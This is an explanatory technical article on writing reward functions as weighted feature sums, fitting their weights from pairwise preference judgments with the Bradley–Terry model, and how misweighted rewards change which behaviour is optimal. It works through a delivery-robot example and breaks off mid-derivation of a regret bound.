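# Fitting reward weights from pairwise preferences, and how the weights affect the learned policy

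## Reward functions as weighted sums

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns to act in ways that earn a higher numerical score. The rule that produces the score is the reward function, which somebody usually has to write. In practice it is often a weighted sum. The designer lists the things that matter, such as distance covered, collisions and energy use, and multiplies each by a reward weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Designers can set the weights by hand or infer them from people's judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Either way, training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour the weighted sum scores highest, even if the designer doesn't want that behaviour.

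### Policies, trajectories and returns

The agent is the system that acts, such as the controller of a walking robot or a driving program. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the state changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Training adjusts those probabilities. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of the states the agent went through and the actions it took.

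The reward function gives a number for each step. Adding up those numbers over a trajectory τ gives its return. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, rewards at every step count equally. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0.97, about 5%. Engineers choose γ partly by how well training goes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that 0.97 helped a humanoid robot learn to walk at a commanded speed, while 0.99 worked better for harder whole-body movements such as a dance.

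Most environments are partly random, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories it would produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that of an optimal policy, with both measured by the true reward. If an optimal policy would earn 20 on average and the learned one earns 15, the regret is 5.

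Because regret is measured under the true reward, the one the designer ought to have written, a policy can be optimal for the training reward and still have large regret. Outside of experiments, nobody has the true reward in written form, so practitioners instead use a task metric, a measure of success that they care about and that is separate from the training reward. For a robot hand, it might be the share of attempts in which the hand shuts the door.

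### The linear reward

Call each measured quantity that enters the reward a feature, and write the features at one step as a list φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ). With a matching list of weights w, the linear reward is

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come outside the sum when one adds up a trajectory:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ (w·φₜ) = w·(Σₜ γᵗ φₜ) = w·Φ(τ).

Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals for trajectory τ, discounted if γ is below 1. The return is the dot product of the weights and Φ(τ). *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) therefore represents each trajectory by its Φ instead of by a list of states and actions. Two trajectories with equal totals have equal returns, even if their states and actions are very different.

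Take a delivery robot that can work a shift in one of three ways.

| Behaviour | Deliveries | Bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Careful | 7 | 1 |
| Stationary | 0 | 0 |

Its reward is w_d × deliveries − w_b × bumps, where w_d is the value of a delivery and w_b the penalty for a bump. Each row of the table is one Φ, and the ranking of the three rows depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and doesn't change their order, which is why Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat only the direction of the weight vector as meaningful. A reward with n weights therefore leaves n − 1 independent choices. For the robot, the only choice is how many deliveries a bump should cancel.

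Published rewards have the same form with more terms. The driving simulator CARLA appeared in a paper whose reward function has five:

r = 1·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

The features are the changes since the previous step in distance travelled along the route in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage (c), and the proportions of the car that overlap the pavement (s) and the opposite lane (o). A clean one-kilometre drive that ends 60 km/h faster than it began has a return of 1000 + 0.05 × 60 = 1003. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), which includes this calculation, gives the damage feature a range from 0 to 1. If that range is right, the damage term for a total wreck reduces the return by the same amount as 0.02 millimetres of lost progress.

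Shi and Knox cite a 2000 argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for using a sum rather than a more flexible function. Ng and Russell argued that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because the designer can put any nonlinearity into the features. For example, if high speeds are disproportionately dangerous, speed squared can be a feature.

A weighted sum can't represent some reward functions if the features are poorly chosen. Knox and colleagues mention a driving goal that counts as a success only if the car arrives without a collision. Suppose the features are "arrived" and "collided", each 0 or 1, and success should score 1 and everything else 0. The weight on arriving must be 1 so that arriving safely scores 1, and the weight on colliding must be −1 so that arriving after a collision scores 0. But then a car that collides and never arrives scores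 −1, when it should score 0. No pair of weights gives the right score in every case, so the designer has to add a feature for the combination of arriving and colliding.

### Weights and the other numbers in reward code

Reward code is full of constants, and only some of them are weights. *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged walking robots, lists all fourteen terms of its training reward. Five of them show the range:

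| Term | Feature | Weight | Other constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−error²/σ) | 1.0 | the scale σ |
| Body height | (height − 0.36)² | −1.0 | the target, 0.36 |
| Collision | number of contacts with force above 0.1 | −1.0 | the threshold, 0.1 |
| Foot air time | time in the air − 0.5, summed over landing feet | 1.0 | the offset, 0.5 |
| Joint acceleration | squared acceleration | −0.00000025 | none |

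The first row shows the difference best. Doubling the weight doubles the reward for speed tracking at every size of error. Changing σ changes how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. An error of 0.5 earns 37% of the full amount if σ is 0.25, and 78% if σ is 1. The return is linear in the weight but not in σ. This matters for fitting because the standard method for learning a linear reward from preferences treats the features, including constants such as σ, as fixed and estimates only the weights.

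The robot-training package mjlab stores each reward term's weight in a field called "weight" and everything else in "params", as described on its *Rewards* documentation page. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), a paper on legged robots that imitate recorded movement, lists weights and scales in separate columns. Foot tracking on its quadruped has weight 1.5 and scale 2.0.

Bonuses fit less neatly into a weighted sum. A bonus is a fixed amount that the code adds when some condition holds, and programmers often write the amount straight into the formula. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reproduce, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. They describe it as an unweighted sum, which is how its designers wrote it. But the three amounts act as weights on features that equal 1 when the event happens and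 0 otherwise, so one could fit them like any other weights. The same is not true of the condition, because it usually hides a threshold, such as how near the car must be to count as having arrived.

Such thresholds can matter a lot. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to follow a path marked by waypoints. They found that path following was very sensitive to the spacing of the waypoints and to how close the robot had to get for a waypoint to count as reached. The agents learned to follow paths well only after the team tuned those distances along with the reward weights.

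The importance of a term depends on its weight times the typical size of its feature, so the weight alone is a poor guide. In the *CARO* reward, the summed squared acceleration of the joints has to reach four million before it cancels one full unit of speed tracking, but squared accelerations are large numbers, so the term may well have a noticeable effect. The length of a time step also matters. A fixed penalty per step adds up to four times as much per second at 200 steps a second as at 50, and mjlab by default multiplies every term by the duration of the step to remove this difference.

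### How designers choose the weights

The best evidence on actual practice comes from a survey by Knox and colleagues of 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. Eight teams described how they had arrived at their reward function, and all eight had used some version of trial and error. They wrote down a linear reward, trained an agent on it, watched its behaviour, adjusted the weights or the features, and trained again until the behaviour was satisfactory.

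Eight teams in one field is a small sample. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is widespread elsewhere, but their only evidence is informal conversations with other researchers. In 2026, Shi and Knox still described trial and error as the common method, even among experts.

The method persists partly because there is no principled alternative. Collisions, minutes and litres of fuel have no common unit, and a weight is in effect an exchange rate between two of them. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money, which would make the weights unnecessary, and note that some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. They knew of no driving project that had trained on such a reward. Weights are also harder to set when a reward has many terms. Rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20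 or more, according to Seo and colleagues, who used fewer than ten partly to make tuning easier.

Knox and colleagues have two objections to trial and error. In principle, the reward function defines the problem, so it should not be rewritten to suit a candidate solution. Their practical worry is overfitting, because the designer tunes the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training run, then uses them with others, where their effect is unknown. The survey also gives some reason for concern about the results, since seven of the nine reward functions that could be tested gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash than to leaving the car parked.

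They accept the method in two cases. A designer may correct the reward after learning from an agent's behaviour what the task really requires. A designer may also freely tune guiding terms, which are meant to make learning easier and are not part of the goal, provided that these terms stay separate from the true reward. The driving papers did not keep the two separate. Thirteen of the 19 rewards contained guiding terms, such as a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane. Eight of those thirteen papers were examined closely, and none explicitly identified its guiding terms.

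There are two main alternatives to tuning by hand. One is to automate the search. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, state the problem that such a search has to solve: among all candidate reward functions R, find the one for which the trained policy scores highest on the task metric F,

R* = argmax F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces from R. The formula contains a full training run for every candidate. Li and colleagues put that at hours per candidate in robotics and similar control tasks, and at hundreds of hours for a complete search.

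Chiang and colleagues did this in 2018 with an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes new settings based on how earlier ones scored. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. In the resulting weights for driving to a goal, reaching it adds about 16 to the reward, each time step subtracts 0.446, and a collision subtracts 0.120. The collision penalty looks oddly small, but the task metric counted only arrivals, so collisions affected the search only when they kept the robot from arriving. Later work has used other search methods. *PRISM* (2026), for example, sets the cost weights of a two-armed robot's planner by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the weights and uses it to pick the next ones to try.

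The other alternative is to fit the weights to pairwise preferences, which are judgments that one of two trajectories is better. This usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a trajectory rises with how much its return exceeds the other's. Fitting does not require a task metric stated in advance, a training run for each set of weights, or even real trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted weights for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving from comparisons between invented lists of feature totals, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown against more cases under looser rules.

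## Fitting weights by maximum likelihood

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make people's judgments most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. When the reward is linear, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

### From chess players to trajectories

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form each player i has a positive strength πᵢ, and

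P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games in four. Machine learning usually replaces the strength with its logarithm, a score sᵢ that can be positive or negative. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = S(sᵢ − sⱼ), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

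Hamilton and colleagues collect many arguments for this curve. One, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, is that odds should multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. This requirement leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Another argument assumes that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model if they are normally distributed. The two models usually produce very similar fits.

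To apply the model to behaviour, one replaces a player's score with a trajectory's return. Early work on learning from preferences often assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) kept the preference model but computed the reward with a neural network, to handle Atari games and simulated robots without designing features. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and said which was better, typically within three to five seconds. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to learn most of the tasks. The loss has hardly changed since, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents it as standard.

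### The preference loss for a linear reward

Suppose comparison i is between trajectories Aᵢ and Bᵢ. Let yᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers Aᵢ and 0 if the judge prefers Bᵢ. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as ½ and threw out pairs that the judge could not compare. With a linear reward, the difference in returns is

w·Φ(Aᵢ) − w·Φ(Bᵢ) = w·xᵢ, where xᵢ = Φ(Aᵢ) − Φ(Bᵢ).

The probability that the judge prefers Aᵢ is therefore pᵢ = S(w·xᵢ). If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of pᵢ for every comparison that A won and 1 − pᵢ for every comparison that B won. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The result is the preference loss:

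L(w) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Minimising this cross-entropy is the same as maximising the likelihood, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes. A comparison that A won adds ln(1 + exp(−w·x)) to the loss. This term is 0.69 if the weights score the two options equally, 0.05 if they score A higher by 3, and 3.05 if they score A lower by 3, so a confident wrong prediction adds about sixty times as much to the loss as an equally confident correct one.

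Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of measurements through the function S. The preference loss is exactly the logistic regression loss with feature differences as the measurements. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this equivalence to apply classical statistical results. Logistic regression usually adds a constant b, the intercept, to the weighted sum. Here b must be zero because swapping A and B should change p into 1 − p, and S(w·x + b) has that property only when b = 0.

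Leaving the intercept on in the software can prevent it from learning the weights. Preference files often list the winner first, so y is 1 in every row, and the software can then fit the data perfectly just by raising b. An intercept makes sense if people tend to favour the option they see first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe such a term for taste tests and for home advantage in sport. If the order of the options is random, a designer can include the intercept in the fit and leave it out of the reward afterwards.

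Any reward term that adds the same amount to both returns in a comparison cancels. A common example is a fixed penalty per time step. If the two clips in every pair have the same length, the penalty's weight cannot be estimated from any number of judgments.

### Gradient, curvature and procedure

The derivative of S(z) is S(z)(1 − S(z)), which gives a short formula for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight:

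∇L(w) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each comparison contributes its feature difference multiplied by the prediction error to the gradient. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe this as learning from surprise, since an outcome that the current weights already predict confidently hardly changes them. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so Σ yᵢxᵢ = Σ pᵢxᵢ. The feature totals of the preferred trajectories therefore match the fitted model's predictions.

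Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss:

H(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Along any direction v in the space of weights, the curvature of the loss is vᵀHv = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)². Every term is zero or positive, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. If the feature differences xᵢ span every direction, the curvature is positive everywhere and the loss has at most one minimum.

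The fitting procedure follows from these formulas.

1. Fix the features, including any thresholds and scales inside them, and compute the totals Φ for every trajectory.
2. Collect the judgments, and record xᵢ and yᵢ for each.
3. Check that the list of feature differences has rank n, the number of weights. If it doesn't, the data leave some combination of weights undetermined.
4. Start with w = 0 and compute every pᵢ.
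5. Compute the gradient and the Hessian, and replace w by w − H⁻¹∇L. This is Newton's method. If the loss rises, halve the step.
6. Repeat from the new probabilities until the gradient is close to zero.
7. Test the weights on judgments that the fit did not use.

For rewards with thousands of parameters, inverting the Hessian takes too much computation, so practitioners follow the gradient in small steps. Zermelo's iteration, which fits ratings of individual players rather than feature weights, converges reliably but slowly. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), a recent variant is typically much faster.

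### Parameters that enter nonlinearly

The convexity argument holds only if the return is linear in the unknowns, so it doesn't cover fitting constants such as the scale σ in the speed-tracking term. The return is also nonlinear in the discount factor γ, because changing γ changes the feature totals. Christiano and colleagues left out discounting but note that one could infer the judge's discounting from the data.

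Write G_θ for a return with such parameters θ. The preference probability is still S(G_θ(A) − G_θ(B)), and the gradient keeps its form, with ∇G_θ(A) − ∇G_θ(B) in place of x. But the Hessian gains a second term,

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)(∇²G_θ(Aᵢ) − ∇²G_θ(Bᵢ)),

and this term can be negative. The loss may then have several valleys, and the answer may depend on where the search starts.

If only one or two constants enter the reward nonlinearly, a designer can keep most of the advantage of convexity. The designer fits the weights by the convex method for each of, say, ten values of σ, then keeps the value with the lowest loss on held-out judgments. More flexible rewards give up the guarantee that convexity provides. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the hand-coded features of a driving task and added a feature that a neural network learned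 from the same comparisons. The extra feature improved predictions of people's choices.

A small change to the noise model also makes the loss non-convex, even when the reward is linear. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the pair. The probability becomes p = 0.05 + 0.9 S(w·x), so the loss from a single comparison cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. This keeps one mistake from dominating the fit. But the loss curve now levels off at both ends, at different heights, which a convex curve cannot do.

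### The delivery robot

The robot from the previous section can work fast (10 deliveries, 4 bumps), work carefully (7 deliveries, 1 bump) or stand still. Suppose people prefer careful work to fast work in seven of ten comparisons, and careful work to standing still in nine of ten.

| Comparison | Extra deliveries | Extra bumps | Difference in return | Careful preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful against fast | −3 | −3 | 3(w_b − w_d) | 7 of 10 |
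| Careful against stationary | 7 | 1 | 7w_d − w_b | 9 of 10 |

With two kinds of comparison and two weights, the fit can match both frequencies exactly. The model sets the difference in return equal to the logarithm of the odds, so

3(w_b − w_d) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847

7w_d − w_b = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

The first equation gives w_b = w_d + 0.282. Substituting this into the second gives 6w_d = 2.480, so w_d ≈ 0.413 and w_b ≈ 0.696. With these weights, the penalty for one bump cancels the reward from about 1.7 deliveries.

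Newton's method reaches the same answer in four steps from zero.

| Step | w_d | w_b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.863 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.578 | 9.550 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.677 | 9.365 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.695 | 9.359 |
| 4 | 0.413 | 0.696 | 9.359 |

The fitted returns are 2.20 for careful, 1.35 for fast and 0 for stationary. They imply that people would prefer fast to stationary, a pair that nobody compared, about 79% of the time. Good's rule gives the same figure, since dividing odds of 9 by odds of 7/3 gives odds of 27 to 7.

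Suppose people then compare fast with stationary ten times and prefer fast in only six. No pair of weights can match all three frequencies. The best fit moves to w_d ≈ 0.349 and w_b ≈ 0.717, which predicts shares of 75%, 85% and 65%, compared with the observed 70%, 90% and 60%. Ten judgments per pair are too few to draw conclusions from gaps that small. With hundreds per pair, the same gaps would suggest that the reward lacks a feature or that the noise model is wrong.

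If people only compare careful with fast, we have only the first equation, and every pair of weights on the line w_b = w_d + 0.282 has the same loss. These comparisons don't determine the ratio of the weights. They don't determine the best behaviour either, because standing still has the highest return wherever w_d is below about 0.047 on this line. More comparisons of careful with fast would locate the line more accurately, but they wouldn't identify a single point on it. The problem is poor coverage, which affects real data sets in less obvious ways.

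### When the best fit is infinite

Suppose people prefer careful in all twenty comparisons. Any weights with w_b between w_d and 7w_d rank every pair correctly, and scaling both weights up lowers the loss. The loss is 0.55 at (w_d, w_b) = (1, 2), 0.025 at (2, 4) and 0.00006 at (4, 8). It approaches zero but never reaches it, so no weights minimize it, and the fitting procedure keeps increasing them until it reaches a step limit or runs out of numerical precision.

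Statisticians call this complete separation. Separation can also be partial. If careful wins seven of ten against fast but ten of ten against stationary, w_b − w_d stays at 0.282 while both weights grow without limit. Butler and Whelan set out the general conditions and observe that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimate is infinite.

Separation is common when there are few judgments. If the feature differences are linearly independent, any set of answers has weights that reproduce it. For example, a reward with fourteen terms can perfectly fit the answers to fourteen such comparisons, even if someone chose the answers by tossing a coin.

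Large neural networks have this problem even with much more data. Preference data for language models often contain only one judgment for each pair of answers, and the network may have billions of parameters. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that if one answer always wins, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward. The paper also argues that when a language model is trained directly on the preferences, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model slows that movement but doesn't change where the model ends up.

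The most common remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss:

L(w) + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For any λ above zero, the penalised loss has exactly one minimum, and it is finite. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, use this form for trajectory preferences. With twenty unanimous judgments, it gives the robot these weights:

| λ | w_d | w_b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.58 | 2.29 |
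| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.53 | 3.70 | 2.41 |

The size of the weights here comes from λ, not from the judgments. Their ratio is much more stable, but people's preferences don't fully determine it either, since every ratio between 1 and 7 ranks the pairs correctly. The penalty also depends on the units. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its weight a thousand times larger and its penalty a million times larger, so one should put the features on comparable scales first.

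Adding the penalty is equivalent to assuming that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and taking the most probable weights after seeing the data. A full Bayesian method keeps the whole distribution over weights instead of only its peak. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) starts with a prior restricted to weight vectors of length at most 1, multiplies it by the likelihood of each answer, and samples from the result. If all the weight vectors along a line fit the data equally well, the samples spread out along that line, so the designer can see that the data don't determine the weights.

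A penalty hides that problem. With only the careful-against-fast comparisons, the data move the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the penalised solution always has w_d = −w_b. For a very small λ, it is w_d ≈ −0.141 and w_b ≈ 0.141. This solution is unique and finite, but it penalises the robot for making deliveries. A more sensible prior would favour a positive weight on deliveries, but the designer has to supply that information.

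Other remedies work on the same principle. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses a small perturbation to obtain finite ratings, and found in numerical studies that the size of the perturbation hardly affected the ranking. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their penalty to keep the loss on held-out judgments between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For language models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data, which limits overfitting by stopping early.

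### Standard errors and the next comparison

The Hessian H at the fitted weights also gives their standard errors. In this model, H equals the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. With many judgments, the estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹.

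For the robot's original twenty judgments, with weights in the order (w_d, w_b),

H = [63.0, −25.2; −25.2, 19.8] and H⁻¹ = [0.032, 0.041; 0.041, 0.103].

The standard errors are therefore 0.18 for w_d and 0.32 for w_b, which are large compared with the estimates of 0.41 and 0.70. The choice between careful and fast depends on w_b − w_d, which is 0.28 with a standard error of 0.23, so twenty judgments aren't enough to rule out that people on the whole prefer the fast robot. These standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the judgments were independent. Ten answers from one person who has already made up their mind contain less information than ten answers from ten people.

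Each comparison adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information, so a comparison is most useful when its options differ a lot in their features but people are nearly evenly split between them. Shen and colleagues liken a comparison with a near-certain result to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

D-optimal design, a standard way to choose the next question, picks the one that most increases the determinant of H. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the determinant is inversely related to the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of weights that remain plausible. For the robot, repeating either of the original comparisons once would raise the determinant by 10%, while one comparison of fast with stationary would raise it by 26%. Comparing a hypothetical shift of 20 deliveries and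 12 bumps with a stationary robot would triple it, because the current weights give those two options almost equal reward and small errors in the weights would strongly shift the predicted answer toward one or the other.

The last figure relies on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the noise in a judgment stays the same however large the quantities are. That assumption may fail, because a person who can weigh 3 deliveries against 3 bumps may be much less precise when weighing 20 against 12.

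Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing comparisons with three open language models and two data sets. Two versions of D-optimal design, applied to the final linear layer of the reward network, gave the best and most stable results. But existing reward models judged the comparisons in place of people, so the experiments don't show whether people could have judged them reliably.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, looked at that difficulty. A popular rule called volume removal selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. They proved that a question with two identical trajectories is an optimal choice under this rule, although it reveals nothing. A less extreme case is a robot that asks whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They proposed choosing questions by information gain:

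(uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known).

The second term removes questions that would be hard even for somebody who knew exactly what they wanted. The same formula also determines when to stop, which is when the best remaining question would yield too little information to justify asking it. In later user studies, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that information gain led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and avoided questions whose options looked the same to users.

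*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that different reward functions often lead to the same optimal policy, so effort spent telling them apart can be wasted. In the robot example, D-optimal design selects the comparison of fast with stationary. Ten more questions of that kind would reduce the standard error of the difference in return between careful and fast from 0.69 to 0.61, while ten more direct comparisons of careful with fast would reduce it to 0.49. If the owner only needs to decide between those two behaviours, the direct comparison is better, even though it reveals less about the weights overall.

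### What the scale of the weights means

Doubling both of the robot's weights leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters the predicted judgments. The predicted probability that a person prefers careful to fast rises from 70% to 84%, and that of preferring careful to stationary rises from 90% to 99%. The twenty observed judgments are about seven times less probable under the doubled weights. The overall size of the fitted weights therefore measures how consistent the judgments are. Many papers make this explicit by writing the probability as S(β w·x), where a larger β means less noise. The data determine only the product of β and w, so one can fix β at 1 and fit w alone.

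*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal more about the reward than perfectly accurate ones. If people always chose the option with the higher return, the ranking careful, fast, stationary would show only that the penalty for a bump is between 1 and 2.5 times the reward for a delivery. With the noise, how often people choose each option narrows this range to a single number, because people disagree more when the returns are closer.

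Skalse and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. With the 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the robot's original judgments give w_d ≈ 0.525 and w_b ≈ 0.844 instead of 0.413 and 0.696. The weights are larger because the random answers account for some of the disagreement, and the ratio w_b/w_d falls slightly, from 1.68 to 1.61. The fit also can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person. Seven people who always prefer careful and three who always prefer fast produce the same data, and so the same weights, as one person who prefers careful 70% of the time, although only that person's inconsistency is noise in any ordinary sense.

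The scale of the weights affects behaviour when part of the reward stays fixed. Suppose the owner fits the two weights and then adds an electricity charge by hand, at 0.3 per unit. A working shift uses 8 units at either speed, so the charge is 2.4. This lowers the careful robot's return from 2.20 to −0.20, so standing still is now best. With doubled weights, the careful robot would earn 4.39 − 2.4 = 1.99 and would remain best. A designer who combines fitted and hand-set terms has to put them in common units, but the size of the fitted weights reflects the noise in the judgments, which is unrelated to the price of electricity. Including every term in the comparisons is safer.

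Scale also matters when training rewards something besides the return. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is a coefficient α times a measure of how random the policy is. If the robot chooses one behaviour per shift, the best policy then picks each behaviour with probability proportional to exp(G/α), where G is that behaviour's return. With the fitted weights and α = 1, the robot is careful in 65% of shifts, fast in 28% and stationary in 7%. Doubling the weights changes this to 84%, 15% and 1%. Halving α instead would have the same effect.

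Language model training usually includes a KL penalty on the policy's departure from a reference model, and the penalty's coefficient interacts with the scale of the reward in the same way. Some systems remove the fitted scale before training. Christiano and colleagues, for example, normalised the learned reward to zero mean and constant standard deviation. The balance between the reward and the entropy or KL term then depends on the normalisation and the coefficient, and no longer on how consistent the judges were.

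## When wrong weights make the wrong behaviour best

A misweighted reward function contains the right features in the wrong proportions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish this from two other errors, using road traffic as an example. Suppose the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions. A training reward that includes both but penalises acceleration too lightly is misweighted. A reward that uses average speed instead of commute time has the wrong feature, which they call an ontological error. A reward that measures speed only on motorways has too narrow a scope, and optimising it may push congestion onto local streets. All three training rewards are proxies, or imperfect substitutes for the true reward.

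Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the line between misweighting and wrong features is partly a convention. The distinction still matters because fitting can correct a wrong weight but can't add a missing feature.

### Switching thresholds

In the delivery robot example, with the reward for a delivery fixed at w_d = 1, the return is 10 − 4w_b for fast work, 7 − w_b for careful work and 0 for standing still. Fast work beats careful work when w_b is below 1, and careful work beats standing still when w_b is below 7. If the true penalty w_b is 1.7, about the ratio that people's judgments gave in the previous section, the true returns are 3.2 for fast work, 5.3 for careful work and 0 for standing still.

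| Penalty used in training | Best behaviour | Regret if the true penalty is 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fast | 2.1 |
| Between 1 and 7 | Careful | 0 |
| Above 7 | Stationary | 5.3 |

A penalty of 6.8, four times too high, causes no regret, and neither does 1.01, but 0.99 causes a regret of 2.1 per shift. Regret stays flat across each range and jumps at the thresholds, so a designer can't judge the harm from a wrong weight by the size of the error alone.

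The same pattern holds for any linear reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains it with a graph of return against weight. Each policy is a straight line, and the upper edge of the lines gives the best achievable return at each weight. That edge is convex and made of straight pieces, and the best policy changes at each corner. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best value is piecewise linear for any number of weights. With three or more weights, the thresholds are surfaces that divide the space of weights into regions, each with its own best policy.

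Some behaviours are never best, whatever the weights. Suppose the robot could also work at a medium speed, with 8 deliveries and 3 bumps. Alternating between fast and careful shifts averages 8.5 deliveries and 2.5 bumps, which is better on both counts, so no penalty makes medium speed the best choice. The survey describes a similar case, in which a mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, but every set of prices favours a site with only one. Representing that preference requires a nonlinear reward.

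A short calculation shows how much a weight error can cost. Let w be the true weights and v the training weights. Let Φ* be the expected feature totals of the truly best policy and Φᵥ those of the best policy under v. Then

regret = w·(Φ* − Φᵥ) = (w − v)·(Φ* − Φᵥ) + v·(Φ* − Φᵥ).

The last term can't be positive, because no policy has a higher return than Φᵥ under v. Therefore

regret ≤ (w − v)·(Φ* − Φᵥ).

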